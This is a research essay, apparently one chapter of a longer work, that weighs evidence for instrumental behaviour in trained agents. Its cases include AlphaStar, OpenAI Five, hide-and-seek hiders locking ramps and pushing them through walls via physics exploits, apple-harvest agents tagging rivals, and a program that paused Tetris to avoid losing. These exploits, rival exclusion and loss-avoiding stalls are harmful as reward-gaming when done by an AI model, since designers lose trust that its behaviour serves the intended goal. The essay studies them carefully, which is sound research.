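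This is only moderate evidence against the idea that AlphaStar had discovered a generally better strategy. It is one person's recollection rather than a count, and professionals may avoid a strategy because it doesn't suit how humans play. AlphaStar could control soldiers with unusual precision, so it might have been able to win fights with a smaller army and use the saved resources for workers. A human who built the same economy could lose the game for lack of soldiers.

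The same precision makes AlphaStar's ten wins weak evidence that the extra workers helped. DeepMind argued that its agents won through better economic and battle decisions rather than faster clicking. Korzekwa thought speed was probably the main reason. In every game that AlphaStar won against MaNa, it acted with perfect accuracy at a rate of nearly 500 actions a minute or more during some five-second stretch of combat. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding 400 to 450 in combat without padding the count with repeated or non-combat commands. If AlphaStar won through speed, it could have won despite wasting minerals on extra workers.

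In a later exhibition game, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move its view around the map as a human does. MaNa repeatedly made small attacks on AlphaStar's base, which drew its army back and forth. By one viewer's account, AlphaStar had a much higher income than MaNa when these attacks began. A single game against a newly trained agent is weak evidence, but it shows that extra income was not always enough to win.

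The most useful experiment would be to cap AlphaStar at 16 workers per base, then at 24, and compare its win rates with those of the uncapped agent. Playing each version against opponents that raid and opponents that never do would also test the insurance explanation, because the cap should hurt more against raiders. If the cap made no difference against either, the surplus was probably a harmless habit. Vinyals and colleagues used 11,000 full games to estimate each rating in one set of tests, and that many games per version would be enough to distinguish a difference of two percentage points in win rate from chance. A second experiment could retrain the agents under the cap, as with red's logs in the river game.

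### OpenAI Five earned reward for gold and denials

OpenAI Five's designers, by contrast, rewarded acquisition and denial directly. The system beat the world champions of the team game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Heroes gain gold and experience largely by killing small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. The hero who strikes the killing blow, or "last hit", collects the gold. A hero can also "deny" an enemy this gold by killing one of its own team's creeps first.

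Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list every term of the reward. These are the ones that bear most on acquisition and denial:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 for every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |
| Spending one unit of gold on items without using the courier | +0.0006 |
| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 |
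| Last hit | −0.16 |
| Deny | +0.15 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

Berner and colleagues assigned negative values to last hits and hero kills to offset part of the large reward that agents already received for the resulting gold and experience. A last hit still earned about 0.4 overall.

They also subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own reward. If both teams gain gold at the same rate, the gold terms cancel out, so in effect the agents earned reward for gaining gold faster than their opponents. The subtraction also gave the agents a second reward for denial. If an enemy hero is about to make a last hit worth 0.4, preventing it raises the reward of each of the agents' five heroes by 0.08, or 0.4 in total. A deny that prevents it can therefore earn the team up to 0.55, of which only 0.15 appears in the table as a reward for denying.

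The gold reward was large compared with the reward for winning. At the start of a game, before any sharing between teammates, a hero that gained 834 units of gold received as much reward as it would for a win. Berner and colleagues reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour it took about 3,900 units to match a win. Discounting had the opposite effect because it reduced the value of a distant win. One experiment started from an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, a measure of how far ahead rewards still count substantially. For that agent, a win 20 minutes away was worth about 0.006 at the start of the game, the same as one unit of gold. Longer horizons improved its play, but even at 12 minutes, the longest they tried, the same win was worth only about 160 units. Much of the time, gold was therefore a more immediate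 incentive than the win it was meant to help achieve.

Even with this reward, OpenAI Five did not hoard in any obvious way. Early in training it favoured large fights over building resources, and could not recover if it fell behind. Later versions concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and when losing, they avoided fights to gather more. The final agent used resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

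The set-up may explain why. The agents earned reward for gaining gold and did not lose it by spending the gold, so the reward encouraged a high income but gave unspent gold no value in itself. Hand-written scripts also removed many of the decisions in which agents could have shown a tendency to save. The scripts bought most items on a fixed schedule. Early in the game, they also replaced single-use items, such as those that heal a hero, whenever an agent used one, so agents had little reason to save them.

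Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent that was rewarded only for winning or losing, with a horizon of one hour. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward, but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program. After watching its games, they judged that it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Collecting gold from creeps is a large part of early play, so the gold reward may have taught OpenAI Five to gather sooner than a reward for winning alone would have. Comparing last hits and denies per minute in the two agents' games would test this directly, because they played the same game and one of them was never rewarded for either.

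## Why did hide-and-seek agents lock away tools their opponents could use?

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to lock ramps out of the way only after the seekers had learned to use them to climb into the hiders' shelters. For about 85 million games before that, the hiders built shelters and left the ramps alone. This order is good evidence that locking the ramps served to keep them from the seekers, but much weaker evidence that any agent foresaw what an opponent could do with a ramp.

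The hide-and-seek agents started from random weights, had no human games to copy, and earned no reward for touching objects. Their locking of tools is therefore harder to attribute to imitation or direct reward than similar behavior in strategy games. AlphaStar began by imitating human players, and OpenAI Five earned reward for denies (killing its own units so that opponents gain less from them).

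### How the game worked

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between a team of one to three hiders and a team of one to three seekers. They play in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps, and the layout changes from game to game. On each scoring step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward.

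A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, called the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and neither team scores. The hiders therefore have 96 steps to prepare for 144 scoring steps, and a team's undiscounted return lies between −144 and 144. The discount factor is 0.998 per step, so at the start of the game a reward of 1 is worth about 0.83 if it comes on the first scoring step and about 0.62 if it comes on the last. Because rewards are discounted this slowly, work that brings none for a hundred steps can still be well worth doing.

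Agents can grab boxes and ramps, move them, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. This rule matters for denial because seekers could otherwise unlock a ramp the hiders had locked, losing little more than a moment. The designers gave no reward for denial, but they gave hiders an easy and lasting way to do it, and 96 steps in which seekers could not interfere.

According to OpenAI's account, each agent acts on its own observations and memory, and receives no information about objects behind it or out of its line of sight. All the agents learn through self-play. Besides the reward for hiding or seeking, they receive only a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

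*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising behaviour in AI systems, explains where that penalty came from. In early versions the arena had no edge, and the hiders learned to win every time by grabbing a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty, presumably in case the agents found a way out. The hiders took the wall because they needed cover, not to deny it to the seekers.

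### Six stages of play

Baker and colleagues identify six stages, each of which put new pressure on the other team.

| Stage | New behaviour | Total games played, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers take ramps to the shelters and climb in | 100 million |
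| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), and the others from Baker and colleagues.

Locking away the ramps in stage 4 is close to a pure case of denial. A ramp at the edge of the arena does nothing for a shelter elsewhere, and dragging it to the edge takes time that the hiders could have spent building. The order of the stages also roughly reproduces the river game's test for denial, which walled off the rival. For 75 million games, the seekers did not use ramps and the hiders did not lock them away. Once the seekers began to climb the ramps, the hiders started locking them away within about 10 million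 games.

This comparison has a weakness, because the hiders at stage 4 had also trained for longer and might eventually have started locking ramps whatever the seekers did. Training hiders against seekers that cannot climb would settle this. Still, the hiders probably had no general habit of locking whatever they could reach, because they had been locking boxes since stage 2 and such a habit should have spread to the ramps much sooner.

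Locking the ramps did not fully protect the hiders, because seekers could still climb a locked ramp. In stage 5, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box. Agents can push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker that grabs the box beneath it can ride the box to the hiders' shelter. OpenAI called this "box surfing", and it may or may not count as an engine exploit.

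In stage 6, the hiders locked all the boxes, the other tool that surfing requires, including those they did not need for a shelter. Locking the extra boxes helped the hiders only because the seekers could no longer move them. As when red holds eight logs, this is both denial and, in a loose sense, hoarding.

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the OpenAI team, who suspected after the fourth that training had run its course. Box surfing did surprise them. Ramp-locking is therefore a good example of a behaviour that the designers did not reward directly, but not of one that surprised them.

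Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked, both in the preparation phase and over the whole game. Those figures can show that hiders began to move and lock ramps before the seekers were free to act, but not why they did so. OpenAI points out that total movement doesn't even show an object's direction, so dragging a ramp to the edge of the arena could produce the same number as dragging it into a shelter. The descriptions of shelters, ramp defence and surfing come from people watching the games.

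### How much was the locking worth?

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often do not have time to lock every box. With nine boxes, for example, a lone hider who must also build a shelter has fewer than 11 preparation steps to reach and lock each box. Three hiders who divide the work have 32 steps per box.

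Locking the boxes could have helped the hiders even while their reward fell, because the seekers' continued improvement was also lowering it. Suppose the hiders' average falls from 20 to 10 while they learn to lock boxes. Without the locks it might have fallen to −10, in which case the locks added 20 points. One could measure the locks' value by limiting the final hiders to locking the boxes they use for shelter, as with the cap on red's logs.

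*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports the first four stages again, using a different learning algorithm and a small version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. The hiders' average reward per game was about −20 while they only ran away, and about 30 once they learned to block the door with the box. It fell to about 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, then rose to about 40 when the hiders learned to take the ramp into the room, or to push it far from the wall and lock it.

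Each step on which the hiders are hidden rather than seen is worth 2 points, the difference between +1 and −1. The rise from 25 to 40 therefore means the seeker saw them on about 7.5 fewer steps in a game of 80. Ramp defence probably does not explain the whole rise. The seeker's climbing had lowered the hiders' score by only about 5 points, and they finished 10 points above their score before any seeker climbed. They must have improved in some other way too, perhaps by blocking the door faster. But a seeker with free access to the ramp might have kept getting better at using it, in which case the averages understate the effect of the defence.

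In this small game, training also ended with ramp defence. The researchers describe the result as an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The hiders keep removing the ramp even though the seeker can no longer get in, because the seeker would use the ramp if it were within reach. Someone who watched only the finished agents would rarely see a seeker climb anything, and might conclude that the hiders were guarding the ramp for no reason.

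### Other rules, other ways to keep a tool from a rival

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a single-room version of the game in which agents could not lock ramps, and the hiders pulled the ramp into their room instead. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI on another method, in which hiders exploited the way the physics engine handled contact. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, the ramp passed through the wall and out of the game. This denied seekers the ramp more completely than locking it, because they could no longer reach it.

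The three methods look different, but all of them keep seekers from using a ramp against a shelter, and that is what affects the hiders' return. The hiders in the single room trained without ramp locks from the beginning, so training had plenty of time to find something else that worked. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that they understood what they were trying to prevent and picked a suitable means. A more revealing test would be to disable the locks for hiders that had always relied on them and see whether they pulled the ramp inside in their first few games.

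In one variant with food, hiders could also earn reward from the food, and they built their forts around it. In another, hiders had to protect the food from the seekers, and they used the preparation phase to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in while they could not yet move. These accounts come from watching games, not from statistics, but they fit the view that what the agents built depended on the reward. The second variant also shows how much denial can depend on the rules, since seekers that could move from the first step would presumably have been much harder to imprison.

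Fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues made the worlds less varied. This may be because varied layouts sometimes place a seeker and a ramp beside a wall, where an unskilled agent might climb over by accident and learn from it. The 2023 experiment offers some support. Its training method restarted games from positions in which agents were learning quickly, and at the ramp stage it mostly chose positions with the seeker near the walls. The agents reached the final stage with half as much experience as ordinary self-play needed.

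Batch size, the amount of data in each training update, also mattered. OpenAI reports that agents trained with its two smallest batch sizes, 8,000 and 16,000, never reached ramp defence within their allotted number of games. Such failures can have an indirect cause, because anything that stops the seekers from learning to climb also removes the hiders' reason to lock the ramps, even if the hiders are able to learn it.

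One attempted replication provides little evidence about denial. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) trained agents that could fly, so they left out the ramps, which a flying seeker would not need. The hiders learned to block doors and windows, but they were rewarded for each opening they closed and trained on increasingly difficult levels. In a run without those levels, hiders learned only to run away.

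Kamal and colleagues also present their result as a large gain in speed because their agents built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original experiment, but the original figure counts games. At 240 steps each, 25 million games come to 6 billion steps, so the gap is much larger than the one they present. The reward for closing openings probably explains much of it.

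### Agents rewarded only for novelty

Baker and colleagues also put agents in the same kind of world but rewarded them for novelty instead of for playing hide-and-seek. In the simplest design, the program counted how often each state had occurred and rewarded the agent for reaching rare ones. In one version, a state was only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so the agent earned reward for moving boxes to new places. In another, it was everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

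Agents in the first version moved boxes a good deal. Baker and colleagues compared how far the boxes moved and found that agents interacted with objects less as the definition of a state became more detailed, probably because an agent that can reach a new state by turning round or walking across the room doesn't need a box. OpenAI also judged from the agents' behaviour that the novelty-seekers moved objects in an undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents did things a person could easily interpret, such as building shelters.

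This comparison bears directly on instrumental convergence because not every reward in this arena encouraged control over objects. Boxes were valuable to hiders and to agents rewarded for new box positions, but not very valuable to agents rewarded for every kind of novelty. Locking boxes would hinder an agent rewarded for new box positions, because a locked box can't be moved.

However, the novelty-seekers in this comparison had both a different reward and no opponent trying to defeat them. If two of them had competed to find more new box positions, each might have gained by keeping boxes from the other. Training a lone agent to stay out of sight of a fixed camera could separate the effects of the reward and the opponent. The agent would probably still build cover, but with no opponent to climb the ramp, it would have no reason to lock it away.

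### What self-play teaches, and what it says about foresight

A short calculation shows why denial had to wait for the seekers. Let q be the chance that the seekers will use an unlocked ramp to get into the shelter, and s the number of steps for which they would then see a hider. Let e be the number of extra steps in view that the hiders suffer because they spent time on the ramp instead of the shelter. If a lock always works, and ignoring discounting, locking the ramp raises the hiders' return when

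q > e/s

Suppose a successful climb exposes the hiders for 60 steps, locking the ramp exposes them for 3, and each exposed step lowers their score by 2 points. Locking the ramp then raises their expected score if the chance of a climb is above 5 per cent. Before stage 3 that chance was close to zero, so locking a ramp would have lowered their score by about 6 points a game. If seekers climb in half of all games, locking raises it by an average of 54 points. The ramp is the same in both cases, and the value of locking it changes only because the seekers have learned to use it.

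Self-play produces this change without anyone arranging it. When the hiders succeed at building shelters, the seekers have a reason to learn to climb, which in turn gives the hiders a reason to lock the ramps. The hiders can learn this from occasional games in which one of them happens to move or lock a ramp and the team does better than usual. They already knew how to drag and lock boxes, which may be why they learned to counter the seekers in only about 10 million games. The seekers had taken 75 million games to learn a longer sequence, because they had to fetch, place and climb a ramp before there was any sign that it helped. Baker compared the process to a beneficial mutation that puts pressure on other organisms to adapt, though he told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI was not modelling evolution.

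Training rewarded the hiders for results against the seekers they actually faced, and when the hiders first had shelters to protect, those seekers did not climb the ramps. Even a hider that predicted its opponents perfectly would have left the ramps alone. The 75-million-game wait is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents could plan. It does count against the idea that they set out to secure every useful tool in advance because tools are generally worth controlling.

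Within a single game, fully trained hiders acted in advance, locking ramps during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move and had given no sign of what they would do. This may be planning. Training could also have produced a fixed response, like the log-collecting reflex in the river game, based on experience from earlier games rather than foresight.

One way to tell these apart would be to raise the arena's inner walls until no ramp could reach the top. Hiders that lock ramps because they expect seekers to climb should stop locking them, while hiders with a fixed response should continue. Continued locking would be harder to interpret, since the hiders might simply never have needed to notice how high a wall was. OpenAI has released code for the game and some trained policies, so outside researchers could attempt this test.

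Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether they organised their knowledge in a humanlike way. OpenAI's attempts to retrain them on new tasks gave mixed results. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who did not work on the project, asked whether research like this aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce the problem-solving that humans and other higher animals manage in unfamiliar situations. The ramp-locking that Baker and colleagues observed is compatible with agents being fitted to one niche, so it doesn't settle whether Hendrycks and colleagues were right to credit these agents with instrumental goals.

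Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGarten*, had a pretrained AI model play hide-and-seek by writing short programs to control its movements. After each round of five games, the model added notes for later rounds on what had worked. In each game, one hider prepared the scene before one seeker took over. Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, so these strategies took tens of games to appear rather than tens of millions. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of relative efficiency, since their agents started with general knowledge about objects and tools and the 2019 agents had none.

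Chi and colleagues do not describe any hider locking or removing a ramp. If a hider with that background had done so before losing to a climbing seeker, it would have been much better evidence of foresight than anything in the 2019 results. The absence of this behavior is harder to interpret, because the seekers first climbed successfully late in a short run, leaving hiders few games in which to respond, and because the researchers were looking for tool use rather than attempts to prevent it.

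## Do agents shut rivals out when they are paid only for collecting?

Agents rewarded only for collecting apples learn to knock rivals out of play, but mostly where apples are scarce. They do not learn to do this where apples grow back faster than an agent can pick them. Unlike hide-and-seek, these games are not zero-sum, so an agent gains from a rival's loss only if that loss leaves it with more apples.

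Collecting a lot of apples is not hoarding, because an agent earns its reward the moment it picks an apple and cannot store the apple or use it for anything else. Instrumental behaviour is more likely to show up in actions that earn nothing directly, such as firing at a rival, guarding a patch, or leaving apples on the ground so that more will grow.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues put two agents in Gathering, a small grid world with a patch of apples. Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from every available action. The agents usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one to explore. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment, without modelling what it was learning.

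Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in versions of the game that differed in how long a picked apple took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play. They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired the beam divided by the time both agents were in play. This measure is fairly crude because it counts misses and return fire along with planned attacks.

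Agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or removals lasted longer. An ideal agent following the earlier removal calculation would show the same pattern. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

When aggressive and peaceful agents were paired in different combinations, an agent did better by being aggressive whatever its rival did in most of the settings that counted as social dilemmas, although two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones. An aggressive agent could have all the apples if its rival was peaceful and could fight back if its rival was aggressive. Two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

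Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment, and compared the results with those from a second game, Wolfpack. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. The uncooperative policy is to hunt alone.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
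| Less discounting of later rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Discounting matters in Gathering because an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later. In the earlier example with five apples on the board, firing is no longer worthwhile once the discount factor falls below about 0.87. Leibo and colleagues think extra examples in the store of experience help an agent more with dodging than with aiming.

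Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, so the Gathering result does not show that more capable agents are more hostile in general. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a larger network helps with attacking. In Wolfpack, coordinating is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helps with cooperating.

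When apples were very abundant, agents did not learn to attack, even if they discounted later rewards only slightly. This is good evidence that agents in other conditions attacked to get apples, and not because training gives agents a general tendency to remove rivals. But the agents in each condition were trained separately, so the result doesn't show whether an agent trained in scarcity would stop attacking if moved to a board full of apples.

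### A stock of apples that can run out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied apples that agents can wipe out by overharvesting. The chance that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
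| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Once agents collect everything in an area, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. A single hit from the beam removes an agent from play for 25 steps, and neither agent gains or loses reward from the hit itself.

A lone agent learned to harvest without exhausting its apples, but groups of agents learning together went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were not yet good at collecting them. The agents quickly learned not to tag each other because it brought no benefit. They then became so efficient at collecting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

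From about episode 1,500, the total harvest rose along with the tagging and ended slightly above its original level. Agents learned that when very few apples remained, tagging a rival left more for themselves. As training went on, they tagged each other even when apples were increasingly plentiful. The agents had the beam from the start, stopped using it when it was useless, and resumed when apples ran short, which is hard to explain by a fixed tendency to attack.

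The harvest recovered because agents that are out of play cannot pick apples. In a run without the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) concludes from this work that the apples last because agents exclude competitors, not because they voluntarily take less.

Excluding rivals can also make it worthwhile to leave apples uneaten. Suppose a patch has one apple and six empty spots beside it. Each spot has a 1 per cent chance of regrowth per step, so the first new apple takes about 17 steps on average. An agent that expects a rival to arrive sooner should eat the last apple now. If it tags the rival and leaves the apple alone, the patch has about a 78 per cent chance of growing at least one more before the rival returns. Removing a rival in this game can therefore affect how many apples grow, whereas in Gathering, where apples return on a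 timer, it mostly changes who gets them.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives payoffs for a two-agent version of the game. These are an agent's average rewards per step:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival stuns and overharvests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows restraint | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Agent stuns and harvests | 0.9 | 0.06 |

Shutting out a restrained rival triples an agent's reward and raises the pair's total from 0.6 to 0.89. Two agents that took turns excluding each other would therefore average nearly 0.45 each, more than they get from mutual restraint. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma requires mutual cooperation to bring more reward than taking turns in this way, and these figures don't meet that requirement. Perhaps the restrained agents in this test were too cautious, and better ones would have closed the gap. The pair does worst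 when both agents try to exclude each other.

### Territory, walls and inequality

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map. It moved over a smaller area than they did and collected more apples. The others generally exhausted the rest of the map, while the agent with the beam kept a healthy stock of apples in its territory. A lone agent also learned to harvest sustainably, so the agent with the beam probably did so because it had an area to itself, regardless of how it got one.

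When all twelve agents could tag, the wall layout strongly affected who benefited. Perolat and colleagues divided the map into regions and varied how easy the regions were to defend. When each region had a single entrance, rewards became much less equal. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. On the basic single-entrance map, its advantage eventually faded. On a version where the apples in one region were denser and therefore grew faster, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no interior walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

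The agents on these maps had the same reward and abilities, so the inequality can't be explained by some agents having been built to dominate. A small early lead in skill mattered more where one agent could guard a doorway. *SocialJax* (2025) reports that layout also affects overharvesting. On an open map, a single greedy agent can severely reduce the others' returns, typically by eating the last apple in a patch. Doing that much damage on a closed map takes more than one greedy agent, perhaps because walls limit how many patches each can ruin.

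Late in training, an agent using a tagging policy did better than one that never tagged, however many of the others were taggers. The stable outcome was therefore for every agent to tag, although this was not best for the group. Perolat and colleagues say that the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag, while a reviewer for NIPS (2017) thought the chart showed a peak at six. Either way, the group did best with a mix of taggers and non-taggers. The same reviewer suggested giving agents an explicit penalty for tagging in place of the time they lose by doing it. Varying that penalty would also show how much of the tagging occurred because it took so little time.

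McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether a wider variety of rivals changes the outcome. Their version, HarvestPatch, has six players and separate patches of apples, and a hit removes a player for 50 steps. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight distinct agents and drew the players for each episode from the population, so with a population of one, all six players were copies of the same agent. Larger populations were more diverse, meaning that two randomly chosen agents were more likely to act differently in the same situation, but they did not earn significantly different rewards from smaller populations.

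Even with this result, exclusion may have been more common in some populations than in others. Agents in one population might collect as many apples by fighting over patches as agents in another collect by sharing them. One would need to count tags as well as rewards to tell these cases apart.

In a second comparison, how well an agent did depended heavily on the other players. Agents trained on a single map did best when they joined five players trained on 10,000 maps, and agents trained on 10,000 maps did worst when they joined five players trained on a single map. Varied training may have made agents more restrained, and so easier to exploit, or it may just have made them worse at taking apples from a rival. Counts of tags and of apples left to regrow would again help to show which explanation is right.

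### When language models write the policies

A language model that writes an agent's policy as a program can still make the agent shut rivals out, but the existing experiments give the model little reason to do so. Gallego had two language models write Python programs for ten agents in Gathering. In each of three rounds, each model saw its previous program and the agents' average reward, then wrote a new version. In some runs it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, but it was still told to maximise reward.

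One program written from reward alone gave each agent a strip of the map and ranked rules for fighting. If one more hit would remove a rival, the agent fired, turning first if necessary. It also chased wounded rivals up to eight squares away and fired at anyone within two squares. A program written with the extra measures assigned each square to whichever agent could reach it first, and its agents never fired.

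Gallego describes the fighting as a waste of actions, but the average scores suggest that it reduced the harvest only slightly or that not every program included it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten agents together collected 4.58 apples per step under reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the extra measures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they collected 3.47 and 3.53. The map had about 120 apple sites that refilled every 25 steps, so it could supply at most roughly 4.8 apples per step, and Gemini's programs collected nearly all of them. A simple program that always walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected only 1.29, so avoiding fights was not enough without some way of dividing up the apples.

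All ten agents ran the same program, which was scored on their average reward. Having one agent tag another was unlikely to raise that score, so it is odd that the model wrote combat rules. The prompt may have suggested them, since it described the game as a social dilemma, called the other agents rivals, and supplied a function named "exploitative_action". The combat rules are therefore weak evidence that rewarding outcomes leads to exclusion.

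Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, went further and had an AI coding agent redesign the prompts, feedback and helper functions. In a four-agent version of Gathering, all four runs ended with agents dividing the map into territories and receiving nearly equal rewards. Their combined harvest rose to about 2.5 apples per step, from starting points between 0.03 and 2.42. Gallego cautions that one program controls every agent, so the task is joint coordination, and self-interested agents would not necessarily settle on the same solutions. A closer comparison with the trained agents would use a separate program for each agent, scored only on that agent's own apples.

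*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with separate interests by having language models play a harvest game directly. Five agents shared an orchard for five trials of up to 400 steps. Each agent saw only its own score and kept notes between trials. Every team exhausted the orchard, but a team of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it productive for much longer than the others because its agents waited for apples to regrow.

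When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped waiting, and its score fell to about their level. It wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Guo and colleagues used the same seeds and prompts in both settings, so the change in co-players is the likely cause, although three seeds per setting is a small sample. The agent was trying to eat apples before its rivals did, which leaves less for them. This is better described as competition than denial, because the agent wanted the apples and nothing in that note suggests it took any just to keep them from others.

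### Is removing a rival denial or competition?

Tagging a rival to get more apples is both denial, because the agent acts to keep apples from the rival, and competition, because the agent wants those apples for itself. By contrast, the hiders that dragged ramps to the edge of the arena had no use for them there. None of the trained agents described above clearly made an effort to keep a rival from apples that the agent couldn't have used itself.

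Walling off the rival, as suggested for the river game, would not work well as a test here because an agent cannot tag a rival that its beam can't reach. Keeping the rival within range and changing what the rival can do would be more informative. The table shows the behaviour expected from agents with different reasons for tagging.

| Change to the rival | Tags to get apples | Tags in self-defence | Tags out of habit |
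|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot pick apples | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| It cannot fire | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| It can do neither | Stops | Stops | Continues |

An agent may have more than one of these reasons, and it needs a way to tell that a rival is harmless. Marking harmless rivals with a different colour would help only if the agent had trained with both harmless and harmful rivals.

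One could test for denial without competition by adding apples of a second colour that reward only the rival. If the agent tags a rival that picks these apples but ignores one that picks nothing and cannot fire, it is denying the rival apples that the agent itself cannot use. Rewarding an agent only for collecting does not favour this behaviour, but the behaviour might still appear if the agent learns a crude rule such as firing at any rival near apples.

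The harvest games need one more control, because an agent might tag a rival to protect the stock of apples. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) allows for this by counting a zap as defection when it hits an agent that is not itself defecting. The control could pair a trained tagger first with a rival that never takes the last few apples in a patch, and then with one that strips every patch it reaches. If the agent tags only the second rival, it is probably protecting future apples. If it tags both equally, it may be trying to take the whole harvest, or it may never have learned to tell the two apart. This test would be especially useful for the agents that Perolat and colleagues saw tagging more and more, since protecting the stock, self-defence and habit could each explain the increase.

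## Do agents stall, pause or hide rather than lose?

A program that chose its moves by search paused Tetris just before it would have lost, probably because some counters in the console's memory kept rising during the pause. Several agents trained on rewards have also stalled or hidden, in most cases because they had never learned to win, while others died when they could have survived.

### The Tetris pause

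Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, with a note that the work was real. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and its games usually keep facts such as the score or the player's position in fixed places. Murphy played each game briefly and recorded every button press. The program then looked for bytes whose values tended to rise during the recording. It could also rank bytes by importance, so that going from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counted as progress even though the level number fell. It then treated any rise in these values as progress, whatever the bytes measured.

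To choose its moves, the program kept 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting up to 800 frames, or about 13 seconds. Every ten frames, it tried a range of openings in an emulator, tested each of the 40 futures separately after each opening, and added up the gains. It played the opening with the highest total, dropped the worst futures, and made new ones from snippets of Murphy's play. It adjusted how often it tried each snippet but did not train a policy.

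In Tetris, the program cleared no lines. Placing a piece earns a few points, which Murphy thinks encouraged it to stack pieces quickly instead of packing them together. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program pressed start and left the game paused. Its snippets included the start button because a player has to press it to get through the menus.

Murphy does not say why pausing scored well in Tetris, but suggests a reason for a similar pause in Bubble Bobble. On its last life, the program paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds. It unpaused when it randomly found a promising sequence of button presses, then killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy thinks the paused states probably scored as modest progress because some values in memory were still rising, such as the music cursor, which controls soundtrack playback. These rising values had also caused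 trouble during development, when the program sometimes filled its whole list of candidate sequences with ones that pressed no buttons.

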